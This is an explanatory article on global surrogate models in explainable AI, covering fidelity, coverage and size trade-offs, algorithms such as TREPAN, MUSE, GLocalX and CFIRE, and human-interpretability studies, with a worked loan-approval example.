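# Fidelity and simplicity in global surrogate explanations, and how faithful-looking summaries can mislead

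## What a global surrogate is and how it is made

A global surrogate is a small, readable model that imitates a large one. For example, if the large model is a neural network that scores loan applications, the surrogate might be a handful of if-then rules that give the same answer for most applicants. People read the rules to judge the network. The technique belongs to explainable AI, the part of machine learning research that tries to make complex models understandable. It is also called model extraction or rule extraction.

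Researchers call the model being explained a black box. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, defines a black box in *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information* as any AI system whose workings and rationale are opaque or inaccessible to human understanding. Some models are opaque because they are complicated, such as neural networks or random forests (which pool the votes of many decision trees). Others are closed to outsiders because the companies that built them keep them secret.

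### Why one summary of the whole model

A customer whose loan application fails may need only a local explanation, meaning an explanation of a single output. The bank might tell her that it would have approved the loan if her debts had been 15% lower. The person who has to approve the model before the bank uses it, and the regulator who audits it afterwards, need a global explanation, which describes how the model treats applicants in general, including people who have not applied yet. In *Managing explanations*, a paper on how financial regulators can deal with opaque AI, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) likewise write that global explanations matter more to developers, validators and regulators, while local ones matter more to individual customers.

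If the auditor relied on reading many local explanations, someone would have to validate every prediction separately, as Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) point out in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*. Combining local explanations does not fully solve the problem. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, object that a collection of local models does not specify which model applies to which kind of case.

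People want global summaries for different reasons. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) lists validation first among the reasons for wanting a readable model, because users want to see how a system reaches its decisions before they rely on it, especially in a field like medical diagnosis. He also lists scientific discovery, since a model may have learned a pattern in the data that nobody had noticed. Lakkaraju and her co-authors had in mind doctors and judges, who must decide when to rely on a model and whether it is biased. In one practical success, Bastani and his co-authors extracted a decision tree from a random forest that predicted diabetes risk. By reading the tree, they found a problem with cause and effect in the forest, which a physician confirmed.

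The alternative is to use a readable model from the start, so that there is no black box to explain. The ICO recommends giving priority to readable models where the data describe people's social or demographic characteristics, and it notes that such models often perform very well. But on some problems the black box predicts better, and its owner will not want to replace it. In other cases the user can't choose the model. Pérez-Cruz and his co-authors cite a 2024 survey by the UK's financial authorities in which half of the responding firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

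### The recipe

Surrogate methods differ in detail, but most of them follow the same four steps.

1. Choose a set of input cases. Lecture slides from Politecnico di Torino (2024) give two options: the data that trained the black box, or new data with a similar distribution.
2. Run the black box on every case and record its output.
3. Pick a readable type of model and fit it to those recorded outputs.
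4. Test how often the surrogate and the black box agree on held-out data, that is, on cases that played no part in the fitting.

The second step makes the method widely applicable because it requires only the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs. An auditor can do this without having the black box's code or knowing what type of model it is. The surrogate is fitted to the black box's outputs rather than to true outcomes, so whether the applicants in the data repaid their loans does not matter for the fitting.

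The choice of cases in the first step matters because a decision tree divides its cases into smaller and smaller groups as it grows, so the lower branches may be based on very few of them. Bastani and colleagues' algorithm generates more cases for each branch. It estimates from the training data what typical inputs look like, draws artificial inputs that would reach the branch, runs the black box on them, and uses the outputs to choose the next split.

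The fourth step guards against a surrogate that has merely memorised the cases used to fit it, but it does not prove that the surrogate is equivalent to the original. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, notes that most common surrogates need to agree with the original only on a finite set of cases, whereas stricter methods require identical outputs for every possible input in a domain. For an ordinary surrogate, agreement on held-out data estimates agreement on new cases of the same kind, but not on applicants unlike any in the test.

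The same steps can produce a local surrogate if all the cases lie close to a single applicant. A global surrogate has to fit everywhere at once, and *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that it may smooth over regions where the black box behaves quite differently.

### What a surrogate looks like

Four kinds of readable model do most of the work.

A decision tree is a flow chart that starts with a test, for example whether debt repayments take up more than 40% of income. Each answer leads either to another test or to a final output such as "reject".

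A rule list is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that fits a case determines the decision. One example is "if the applicant has missed two payments, reject; otherwise, if income is above 50,000, approve; otherwise, reject."

A decision set also consists of if-then rules, but they have no order, and each can be read on its own. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, prefer this form because a reader of a rule list has to keep all the earlier rules in mind to understand a later one. However, two rules in a decision set may apply to the same person and give different answers, so it needs a way to break ties. Their method favours the rule that agrees with the black box more often. Their surrogate for a neural network that diagnoses depression groups the rules under broader headings. In the group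 for men under 50, one rule outputs "healthy" for a patient with past depression but no insomnia or melancholy.

A linear model is a weighted sum. A lender's might be

$$\text{score} = 0.5 \times \text{income in thousands} - 0.8 \times \text{debt repayments as \% of income} - 10 \times \text{missed payments},$$

with approval for any score above zero. The reader can see from the weights which way each factor pushes and how hard.

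All four are readable only while they stay small. A tree with hundreds of branches is too large for a reader to follow. How much agreement with the original model a surrogate loses as it shrinks is a separate question.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is the share of cases in which the surrogate and the black box give the same output. Write $f$ for the black box, $g$ for the surrogate and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the held-out cases. Then

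$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[g(x_i) = f(x_i)],$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they do not. Accuracy compares a model with the world instead. If $y_i$ is the true outcome for case $i$, the surrogate's accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[g(x_i) = y_i].$$

Two loan applicants are enough to separate them. In the table, approval counts as correct if the person repays.

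| Black box | Surrogate | What happened | Faithful? | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approves | approves | the borrower did not repay | yes | no |
| rejects | approves | the applicant repaid a similar loan elsewhere | no | yes |

A surrogate with perfect fidelity to a bad model is as bad as the model. This is useful to an auditor, who is examining the model and needs the surrogate to reproduce its mistakes. The surrogate's accuracy can differ from the model's only through cases where their outputs differ, so at 95% fidelity the two accuracies are within five percentage points of each other.

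Where the output is a number, such as a predicted house price, exact matches are rare, and a measure of fit replaces the simple share. The ICO's *Annexe 3* suggests R², which is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (g(x_i) - f(x_i))^2}{\sum_i (f(x_i) - \bar{f})^2},$$

with $\bar{f}$ the average output of the black box. A value of 1 means a perfect match, and a value of 0 means that the surrogate does no better than quoting the average every time. Researchers have used many other measures as well. A catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists mean squared error, correlation and several more, so a fidelity figure means little until one knows which formula produced it.

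### TREPAN

An early and influential version of the method is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996). Rule extraction already existed, but many earlier methods worked only for networks with a particular architecture or training procedure. TREPAN uses the network only as an "oracle" that answers any query. It first records the network's output for each training case. It then grows a decision tree, always expanding the node where fidelity could improve most, measured as the share of cases that reach the node times the share of those on which the tree and network still disagree. It considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing a split. If there are too few training cases, it generates artificial ones that satisfy all the conditions on the path to that node. A split may take the form "at least two of these three conditions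 hold", which lets a single node combine several conditions. Growth stops at a size limit, which was 15 internal nodes in the experiments. On four datasets (heart disease, votes in the US Congress and two problems from genetics), the trees matched their networks on between 85.7% and 95.9% of test cases. The procedure does not require the black box to be a neural network, and Craven also applied it to ensembles of networks and to a network that controlled elevators.

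The heart-disease results help explain the appeal of surrogates, because the tree that TREPAN extracted from the network was smaller and more accurate than one learned directly from the patient data. The network classified 84.5% of test patients correctly, the extracted tree 81.8%, and the tree learned from the data by C4.5, a standard algorithm, 71.0%. Surrogates don't always have this advantage. *Faithful to What?* (2025) tested linear surrogates for networks with numerical outputs and found that several followed their network closely but predicted the true values less accurately than it did. Some were less accurate than a linear model trained directly on the data.

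### A loan example

A hypothetical lender uses a black box to decide on loan applications. It holds out data on 1,000 applicants to test a surrogate. Of these, 800 belong to group A and 200 to group B, which might be two ethnic groups, or men and women. The black box approves 480 applicants in group A (60%) and 70 in group B (35%).

The surrogate is a rule list with four rules:

1. If income is at least 50,000 and the applicant missed no payments in the past year, approve.
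2. Otherwise, if the applicant missed two or more payments in the past year, reject.
3. Otherwise, if the applicant has had the same employer for ten years, approve.
4. Otherwise, if debt repayments take up more than 40% of income, reject.

Everyone else gets the answer "approve". This last line is the default rule, which gives the surrogate's output for every case that no stated rule covers. Lakkaraju and her co-authors follow the common practice of setting the default to the black box's most frequent output for those cases.

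Size means how much there is to read, and it can be measured in rules, conditions or, for a tree, nodes. This surrogate has four rules and five conditions, since the first rule contains two.

Coverage is the share of cases to which at least one stated rule applies. The four rules apply to 700 of the 1,000 applicants, so coverage is 70%, and the default handles the other 300.

| Part of the surrogate | Applicants | Same output as the black box | Agreement |
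|---|---|---|---|
| Four stated rules | 700 | 680 | 97.1% |
| Default ("approve") | 300 | 270 | 90.0% |
| Whole surrogate | 1,000 | 950 | 95.0% |

The surrogate disagrees with the black box on 50 applicants, so its fidelity is 95%. It would look more faithful if the count left out cases decided by the default. Lakkaraju and colleagues' 2017 method, for instance, measures disagreement by adding up the mismatches under each stated rule, which would give only 20 here. The method separately rewards high coverage, which limits this problem, but a reader who sees only the figure for the stated rules would not know that the default decides three in ten applications.

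The last quantity, the parity gap (or demographic parity gap), concerns fairness and is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. For the black box it is 60% minus 35%, or 25 percentage points. An auditor would want a gap of that size explained, but it does not prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in income or repayment history. The surrogate has its own parity gap, calculated from its decisions on the same 1,000 people, and the formula for fidelity does not require the two gaps to be equal.

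## How making a surrogate smaller costs fidelity and coverage

The loan surrogate disagrees with its black box on 50 of 1,000 applicants. Its designer could bring that number down by writing more rules, but each new rule gives people more to read. Most surrogate algorithms settle this conflict with a formula. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* gives the general form, in which the algorithm searches for the readable model $g$ that minimises

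$$L(g, f) + \lambda R(g).$$

Here $L$ measures disagreement with the black box $f$, $R$ measures size, and $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of size.

Suppose $L$ counts the applicants on whom the surrogate and the black box disagree, $R$ counts rules, and a fifth rule would correct 8 of the 50 disagreements. If $\lambda$ is 5, the four-rule surrogate scores 50 + 20 = 70 and the five-rule surrogate scores 42 + 25 = 67, so the algorithm adds the rule. If $\lambda$ is 10, the scores are 90 and 92, and the algorithm stops at four. The designer has to choose $\lambda$, because nothing about the black box determines the right value. The designer also chooses how to measure size, and *Context-Adaptive Inference* lists tree depth, the number of rules and the number of concepts as options. Two designers who don't want to mislead anyone can therefore produce quite different surrogates for the same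 model.

### MUSE

MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations) is a working algorithm that uses such a formula. Lakkaraju and colleagues published it in 2019 as the successor to their 2017 method, BETA, which has almost the same objective. Both methods produce a two-level decision set, in which an outer condition selects part of the population and inner rules describe how the black box classifies the people in it. For the lender, an outer condition might be "if the applicant is under 30", and its inner rules might be "if the applicant missed two payments, reject" and "if income is at least 50,000, approve".

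The algorithm first runs Apriori, a standard method for finding combinations that occur often in a dataset, then chooses its conditions only from the resulting list. In the experiments, a combination had to fit at least 1% of cases to make the list. With 1,000 loan applicants, a pattern shared by only nine could not serve as a condition.

MUSE then scores possible rule sets on five quantities.

| Quantity | What it counts | Better if |
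|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Cases that fit a rule but get a different output from the black box, added up over the rules | low |
| Cover | Cases that fit at least one rule | high |
| Rule overlap | Cases that fit more than one rule | low |
| Conditions | All conditions, with an outer condition counted again for each rule under it | low |
| Feature overlap | Features used in both an outer condition and an inner rule | low |

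The objective is a weighted sum, which the algorithm tries to make as large as possible:

$$\lambda_1(P - \text{conditions}) + \lambda_2(O - \text{feature overlap}) + \lambda_3(O' - \text{rule overlap}) + \lambda_4\,\text{cover} + \lambda_5(F - \text{disagreement}).$$

The constants $P$, $O$, $O'$ and $F$ are upper bounds that keep each term from falling below zero. MUSE also has hard caps on size, which in the experiments were 20 rules, five different outer conditions, and seven conditions in any one outer or inner part. A complete rule joins an outer part to an inner part, so it could contain up to 14 conditions.

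Finding the best rule set is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. MUSE uses a local search instead. It starts with the single best rule, and then keeps deleting rules or swapping in new ones as long as the score rises by more than a tiny factor. When no such change is left, it sets the chosen rules aside and searches again among the remaining candidates. After four rounds it keeps the best set it found. For a problem with $k$ caps, theory guarantees a score of at least

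$$\frac{1}{k + 2 + 1/k + \delta}$$

of the best possible score, where $\delta$ is a small positive number. With three caps this is a little under a fifth.

The guarantee is even weaker than that fraction suggests, because it applies to the whole sum, including its constants. The constant $F$ is the number of cases times the number of candidate outer conditions times the number of candidate inner conditions. With 1,000 applicants and 100 candidate conditions of each kind, $F$ is 10 million, and 50 disagreements would lower the last term only to 9,999,950. If the five weights are equal, a surrogate with no rules comes within a fraction of a percent of the best possible score, so the evidence that MUSE finds faithful rules has to come from experiments.

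### Why coverage needs its own reward

The disagreement term doesn't count mismatches under the default rule, so an algorithm that minimized only disagreement and length would do best by deleting every other rule. The default rule would then decide all 1,000 applicants, and it would be "approve", since the black box approves 550 of them.

| | Four rules | No rules |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement as MUSE counts it | 20 | 0 |
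| Conditions to read | 5 | 0 |
| Applicants covered | 700 | 0 |
| Fidelity where a stated rule applies | 97.1% | (no cases) |
| Fidelity under the default | 90.0% | 55.0% |
| Fidelity overall | 95.0% | 55.0% |

The empty surrogate scores best on disagreement and length, although it is wrong about nearly half the applicants. The reward for cover reverses the result. If cover and disagreement have equal weight, the four rules score 700 − 20 = 680 points on these two terms and the empty surrogate scores zero.

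Coverage is only a rough substitute for fidelity. A new rule that approves 100 people whom the default already approves would raise coverage from 70% to 80% without changing any outputs. A rule that rejects only the 30 people whom the default wrongly approves would raise coverage by just three points, but it would raise fidelity from 95% to 98%. MUSE's objective rewards the first rule more for coverage, and it doesn't reward the second for correcting the default.

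Lakkaraju and her co-authors tuned the weights to keep coverage high. They started every weight at 100 and lowered the weights one at a time, requiring at least 95% coverage, at most 5% overlap and at least 85% agreement on a validation sample. The resulting surrogates covered between 95% and 98% of cases. Because the tuning aimed for 95%, this result shows that the target was attainable, but not that short rule sets would cover most cases without such tuning.

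Measured coverage also depends on how coverage is defined. The MUSE paper counts rule lists as having full coverage by design, because the final "else" applies to everyone left over. By that definition, the loan surrogate covers all 1,000 applicants, though its stated rules apply to only 700.

### Fidelity against size in the experiments

To see how faithful an explanation of a given length can be, Lakkaraju and her co-authors approximated a five-layer neural network that diagnosed depression, using records of about 33,000 people. They compared their rule sets with those of two existing rule learners and with LIME, which explains a model through a collection of local linear models.

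In the 2017 paper, Lakkaraju and colleagues reported that BETA reached about 85% agreement with an average of ten conditions per rule, while the other methods needed at least 20 to reach the same agreement. The 2019 paper reports about 80% agreement for MUSE, also with an average of ten conditions per rule, while the other methods again needed at least 20. BETA also reached about 85% agreement with five outer conditions, whereas LIME needed about 20 local regions.

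The method clearly achieves higher fidelity than its rivals with the same number of conditions. Even so, a rule with ten conditions is long, and an explanation with 20 such rules would have 200 conditions. At 80% to 85% agreement, the surrogate still disagrees with the network on about 5,000 to 6,600 of the 33,000 people. Readers also need to know how often a constant answer would agree with the network to judge this figure. In the loan example, always answering "approve" agrees 55% of the time.

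A reader who knows what she wants to ask can use a smaller surrogate. MUSE lets users choose which features appear in the outer conditions, for example smoking and exercise. Lakkaraju and her co-authors simulated 100 random choices and compared MUSE with versions of the two rule learners they had adapted to the same task. At equal fidelity, MUSE used 22% fewer rules than one and 38% fewer than the other, and its rules were shorter.

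### Growing a tree within a budget

Bastani and colleagues' tree extraction limits size more simply, by fixing the number of nodes in advance. The tree starts as a single leaf that assigns every case the black box's most common output. At each step, the algorithm finds the test that best separates cases with different outputs and splits the leaf where the gain is largest. It stops when the tree reaches the chosen size or when no test brings any gain.

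The gain is the drop in a quantity called Gini impurity. For a leaf it is

$$H = p\left(1 - \sum_y p_y^2\right),$$

where $p$ is the share of all cases that reach the leaf and $p_y$ is the share of those cases to which the black box gives output $y$. The part in brackets is zero if everyone in the leaf gets the same output, and one half if approvals and rejections are equally common. For all 1,000 loan applicants together, $H = 1 - 0.55^2 - 0.45^2 = 0.495$. For the 300 applicants under the default rule, of whom the black box approves 270, $H = 0.3 \times 0.18 = 0.054$.

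Because of the factor $p$, small groups lose out when the limit on nodes is tight. Suppose a leaf holds 20 of the 1,000 applicants, half approved and half rejected. The tree can be right about only half of them, yet the leaf's impurity is just $0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.01$, so splitting it can't gain more than 0.01. The algorithm will split larger groups first, and it may reach the node limit before it splits this leaf.

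Thin branches are also why the algorithm generates extra cases. Bastani and his co-authors had 404 patients in their diabetes training data. A tree with 31 nodes has 16 leaves, so on average only about 25 patients reach each leaf. In this experiment, the algorithm drew 1,000 new inputs at a time directly from the part of the input space that belongs to the branch. An older method drew inputs from the whole space and discarded those outside the branch, so it had very few cases deep in the tree.

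As the number of artificial inputs grows, the extracted tree provably converges to the tree the same step-by-step procedure would grow with unlimited data. That tree may not be the best of its size, because an early split that looks good may rule out a better combination further down. The artificial inputs also come from a simplified statistical model of the data, so some may describe patients who could not exist, and the tree may use nodes to match the original model's predictions for them.

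Bastani and his co-authors compared their extracted trees with trees grown by CART, the standard tree-growing algorithm. The table shows fidelity to the black box, with the extracted tree first and the CART tree second.

| Data | Measure | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | F1, higher is better | 0.957 / 0.945 | 0.956 / 0.949 |
| Dermatology | F1 | 0.970 / 0.967 | 0.997 / 0.964 |
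| Prostate cancer | F1 | 0.900 / 0.818 | 0.842 / 0.820 |
| Car fuel economy | Squared error, lower is better | 2.29 / 2.51 | 2.37 / 2.59 |
| Student grades | Squared error | 0.40 / 0.64 | 4.27 / 5.10 |

F1 combines the share of the tree's positives that are also positive for the black box with the share of the black box's positives that the tree finds. It differs from plain agreement, which the comparison gives only for a program that controls a simulated car. The extracted tree matched that program's action 81.3% of the time, and CART's tree matched it 78.6% of the time.

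The extracted trees did better in every comparison, including one on a simulated pendulum. The margin was below 0.02 in three of the six F1 comparisons. The largest margin, 0.082, was on the prostate data, which has only 97 cases, so one would expect fresh inputs to help most there.

### A pattern that no short tree can follow

Better search and more data help only if a good short surrogate exists, and some black boxes have none. For example, a lender's model might check an applicant for three warning signs (a missed payment, high debt and a new job) and approve the application if the number present is even.

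| Missed payment | High debt | New job | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | approve |
| no | no | yes | reject |
| no | yes | no | reject |
| no | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | reject |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve |
| yes | yes | yes | reject |

Assume that all eight combinations of the three signs are equally common. The model approves half of the applicants with a missed payment and half of those without one, and the same is true of the other two signs. Even knowing two of the three signs doesn't help predict the model's decision, so a tree that tests only two has a fidelity of 50%. To match the model exactly, a tree has to test all three signs on every path, which takes eight leaves.

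With $n$ signs the tree needs $2^n$ leaves, or 1,024 for ten signs. A much smaller tree does little better than guessing. With 16 leaves, its fidelity cannot exceed about 50.8%, because a leaf that tests all ten signs always matches the model but covers only about 1 applicant in 1,024, and any other leaf matches it half the time. A step-by-step algorithm such as Bastani and colleagues' would stop at a single leaf, because the first split brings no gain.

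The problem comes as much from the surrogate's form as from the black box, because the rule "approve if the number of warning signs is even" is short when written in words. The combinatorial optimisation survey points out that decision diagrams, in which separate branches can rejoin, handle such patterns compactly. A diagram only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even, so for ten signs it needs 19 tests, while the tree needs 1,023.

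Real lenders are unlikely to count warning signs this way. But whenever the effect of one factor depends on several others, a tree has to repeat tests in different branches, which causes a milder version of the same problem.

### Building up from local rules

Another approach starts with a very long surrogate and shrinks it. *GLocalX* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021) starts with one local rule for each case in a dataset and merges the rules step by step. At each step, the algorithm takes the two groups of rules that apply to the most similar sets of cases. If two rules agree on the output, it joins them into a broader one. For example, "deny clerks aged 50 or over" and "deny anyone aged 40 or over" become "deny anyone aged 40 or over". If two rules conflict, it keeps the more faithful one whole and narrows the other. It keeps a merge only if this does not worsen a score that balances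 fidelity against rule length. At the end, the algorithm discards the least faithful rules, and cases that no rule covers get the majority output.

Cutting back a surrogate's rules reduces their coverage. In one example from the paper, a rule accepts managers aged 20 or over who ask for more than 8,000. After a cut, it applies only to managers aged 20 to 25 who ask for between 8,000 and 10,000. A 40-year-old manager no longer fits the rule, so she gets the default outcome unless another rule applies to her.

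Setzu and his co-authors tested GLocalX on several datasets, including census records used to predict income and records from COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely US defendants are to reoffend. They compared it with a full decision tree and one limited to a depth of four. Each table entry gives fidelity, with the number of rules in brackets.

| Data and black box | GLocalX | Shallow tree | Full tree |
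|---|---|---|---|
| Income, neural network | 91.2% (5) | 90.8% (28) | 91.7% (1,068) |
| Income, random forest | 90.2% (10) | 93.5% (26) | 95.9% (926) |
| COMPAS data, neural network | 75.9% (3) | 78.0% (30) | 78.9% (1,014) |
| COMPAS data, random forest | 87.0% (6) | 88.6% (30) | 90.6% (452) |
| Italian tax fraud, random forest | 85.4% (26) | 83.6% (28) | 85.3% (976) |
| German credit, random forest | 78.6% (2) | 79.6% (28) | 83.0% (76) |

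The amount of fidelity lost by shortening a surrogate varies a great deal. Going from about a thousand rules to five lowers fidelity by half a percentage point for the income network, while a similar cut lowers it by almost six points for the random forest trained on the same data. The 4.4-point loss on the German credit data amounts to only four of the 89 people in the test set.

More rules do not always give higher fidelity. Pooling all 1,515 local rules for the COMPAS network gave a fidelity of 62.7%, because many rules that were right about one case were wrong about others. In a separate test on the income network, trimming GLocalX's output from 53 rules to 10 raised fidelity from 87.2% to 91.1%. On the tax data, trimming from 48 rules to 16 helped, but going from 16 to 9 lowered fidelity from 87.3% to 80.6%. Fidelity does not change predictably with the number of rules, so a designer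 has to test several sizes to find the right one.

These fidelity figures include predictions made by the default. With three rules left, the surrogate for the income network still scored 90.9%, but we can't tell from that score alone how many people the three rules cover. The number of rules can also mislead. The paper's six-rule surrogate for the COMPAS random forest has a fidelity of 86%, but three of its rules are narrower versions of other rules in the set with the same output, so they cover nobody new.

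Later methods also start from local explanations. *ExplainReduce* (2025) selects a small set of local models to replace the full collection. It reports fidelity as an average error, so lower is better, and its numbers cannot be compared with percentages of agreement.

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), in *CFIRE*, defined more carefully where a rule applies. Their algorithm uses a local explainer to find which features mattered for each case, then looks for groups of features that recur. It draws the smallest box, an interval for each feature, around the cases that share a group. If a box contains too many cases with a different output, a small decision tree divides it. Finally, the algorithm picks boxes one by one until they cover the cases it started with. It needs these shortcuts because finding the smallest set of boxes that fits every output is NP-complete, and so is deciding whether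 two boxes would be enough.

Because each box ends where the data end, CFIRE's rules don't apply to cases outside the observed range, which makes them more reliable but lowers their coverage. For example, on a network that predicts whether people will donate blood, CFIRE's rules were correct for 93.3% of the donors they applied to, but no rule applied to a donor whose total donations exceeded 8,500. Anchors, an older method whose rules can extend to infinity, was correct for 89.3%. Anchors scored higher on F1, which here also penalises missing coverage, with 0.893 against 0.835.

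Müller and his co-authors repeated the comparison on 14 datasets with 50 networks each. With no limit on its number of rules, Anchors beat CFIRE on 8 of the 14 datasets, usually with far more rules. On HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit, Anchors scored 0.89 with 68 rules on average, and CFIRE scored 0.86 with 14. When Anchors was also limited to 14 rules, its score fell to 0.56. Limiting the number of rules also left some outputs without any explanation. At CFIRE's size, Anchors lacked better-than-chance rules for at least one possible output in 564 of the 700 networks, compared with 13 for CFIRE.

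### Optimal and exact surrogates

All the algorithms so far take shortcuts, so a poor result may be due to the search. Optimal solvers rule this out by finding the best possible decision tree or rule list of a given size for a dataset. According to the combinatorial optimisation survey, they also work for surrogates if the black box's outputs replace the true outcomes. At predicting true outcomes, optimal trees have been a few percentage points more accurate than trees grown step by step. The solvers are slow, however, and CORELS, a well-known one for rule lists, is practical only with a small number of features. Even an optimal surrogate can have low fidelity if its size is too limited. For the lender who counts three warning signs, the optimal tree with two tests per path has a fidelity of 50%.

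An exact surrogate has 100% fidelity, however large it must be. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) presents an algorithm that turns a random forest into the smallest single tree with the same output for every possible input. The tests in the forest divide the input space into boxes within which the output never changes, and the algorithm finds the smallest tree that separates boxes with different outputs. This problem is NP-hard, as is even checking whether a given tree is equivalent to a given forest.

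The smallest exact tree may still be too big to read. If a forest approved applicants with an even number of warning signs out of ten, its exact tree would have 1,024 leaves. In experiments on six datasets, pruning the exact trees made them much simpler without making their predictions worse. This suggests that many branches of an exact tree draw distinctions that hardly matter for real cases. But a pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match the forest on every input, so an auditor has to estimate its fidelity from a sample.

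Some methods compromise by requiring exact agreement only on the inputs that matter. The survey describes two from 2026 that shrink a forest by dropping and reweighting its trees. One preserves the forest's outputs only for inputs that resemble the data, and the other only for those inputs on which the forest is also confident. The result is still a forest, so a reader may need a further surrogate to understand it.

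Adilova, Kamp and colleagues (2023), in *Re-interpreting rules interpretability*, accepted that a faithful surrogate may need hundreds of rules and summarized the rules instead of shrinking the surrogate. Their algorithm merges rules with similar conditions and nearly equal outputs into broader ones, allowing exceptions up to a limit that the user sets. The user can open a broad rule to see the detailed rules underneath. If a broad rule covers four rules, counting itself, and one of them has a clearly different output, its coherence is 3/4, or 0.75. Coherence is a share of rules, not of cases, so the one exception could apply to most of the cases.

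### Surrogates that leave cases out

A designer can keep a surrogate both short and faithful by reducing its coverage. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) illustrates why with a black box whose boundary between two outputs is a winding curve. A straight line can closely follow a short stretch of the curve but not all of it, so a simpler model is enough when the region is smaller.

The loan surrogate could use this by dropping its default rule. It would then give an output for 700 applicants and none for the other 300, with a fidelity of 97.1% on the 700. Readers would know that it leaves three in ten applicants unexplained, which the overall fidelity of 95% does not show. *Context-Adaptive Inference* similarly recommends marking the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable.

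The survey describes "interpretable companions", a method from 2020 that produces a rule list for part of the input space and leaves the rest to the black box. Each extra rule increases the share of cases the list handles but usually lowers accuracy a little. The method optimises the whole trade-off curve between coverage and accuracy, so the user can choose how many rules to use.

In related hybrid models, the rules decide every case they cover, and the black box decides the rest. If the lender used its four rules this way, they would describe exactly how it treats 700 of its 1,000 applicants, because they would determine those decisions. But 20 of those applicants would get a different decision from the one the black box would have given.

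## What people can work out from shorter and longer summaries

Designers give up fidelity for brevity because they expect people to understand a short surrogate better than a long one. Whether they are right depends on what the reader has to do with it. Suppose a credit officer studies the four rules and the default of the loan surrogate. She might then be able to do any of three things:

- use the summary, by working out which decision the rules give for an applicant
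- predict the black box, by working out which decision the applicant will actually get
- recognise the applicants for whom the rules and the black box disagree

If she applies the rules correctly, she scores 1,000 out of 1,000 on a test marked against the surrogate. The same answers score 950 when marked against the black box, and she can't tell from the rules which 50 are wrong. Knowing that agreement is 97.1% under the stated rules and 90.0% under the default would help a little, because she could treat the default cases with more caution. She still couldn't pick out the 30 mistakes among the 300 people the default covers.

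Real readers also misread rules. Let $a$ be the share of applicants for whom the reader applies the surrogate correctly, and $F$ the surrogate's fidelity. If there are only two outputs, and her mistakes have nothing to do with the surrogate's, she predicts the black box correctly in a share

$$aF + (1-a)(1-F)$$

of cases. The last term covers the cases in which her mistake happens to cancel the surrogate's. With $a$ at 90% and $F$ at 95%, she gets 86% right. A fifth rule that rejected the 30 applicants whom the default wrongly approves would raise $F$ to 98%. But if the extra reading lowered $a$ to 85%, she would get only 83.6% right, and the more faithful surrogate would have made her worse at predicting the black box. It helps her only if $a$ stays above 87.5%. The formula cannot show how quickly reading accuracy falls with length, so researchers have to test it on people.

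### Using the summary

In an early test by Bastani and colleagues, 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning did better with the longer of two summaries. Both were surrogates for the random forest that predicted diabetes risk. One was a tree with 31 nodes, and the other was a much shorter rule list from an existing algorithm. The students answered five questions about each, and could skip any they had not worked out in a minute or two. One question was which group of patients a stop-smoking programme should target to reduce diabetes risk.

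The students answered more accurately with the tree, and the difference was statistically significant. One question about the rule list required them to see that only its first three lines mattered for patients taking arthritis medication, and 65% got it right. On the matching question about the tree, 91% did. A tree shows the whole path to an output, whereas a reader of a rule list has to keep the earlier lines in mind. The same students also studied a program that balances a pole on a moving cart, and they did no worse with a 15-node tree than with a smaller decision set. That difference was not significant.

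Lakkaraju and colleagues measured time as well as accuracy. They gave 33 people an online test about the neural network that diagnosed depression. Each person answered five questions about how the model treats particular kinds of patient, using a surrogate from one of three methods: MUSE, IDS (which also produces decision sets) or BDL (which produces rule lists). Another 11 people answered the same questions with a customised MUSE surrogate. For a question about a patient who smokes and does not exercise, for example, they saw rules grouped by smoking and exercise.

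| Surrogate | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE, customised | 98.3% | 78 seconds |
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| IDS | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| BDL | 83.7% | 369 seconds |

The accuracy figures are based on few answers. If the 33 people were spread evenly over the three methods, each method received 55 answers, and MUSE got about three more correct answers than IDS. The differences in time are larger, and the slow result for rule lists agrees with what Bastani and his co-authors found. Customising the rules halved the time, which suggests that arranging them around the reader's question matters. However, the surrogates differed in length, wording and arrangement, so we can't tell from this test how much of the benefit came from brevity.

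*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) separated these factors by using rules the researchers wrote themselves. They recruited 900 people online and analysed responses from the 367 who passed practice questions. The rules described which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to work out a recommendation, check one, or decide whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer. Across six experiments, the researchers varied the number of lines from two to ten, the length of each line's output, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often the same conditions recurred.

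A newly defined concept is a name for a combination of conditions. For example, a lender could define a "strained" applicant as one who has missed a payment or whose debts take up more than 40% of income, and then use that term in several rules. The table gives the estimated extra time per question for correct answers.

| Change to the rules | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more concept | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
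| One more line | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| One more term in a line's output | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |

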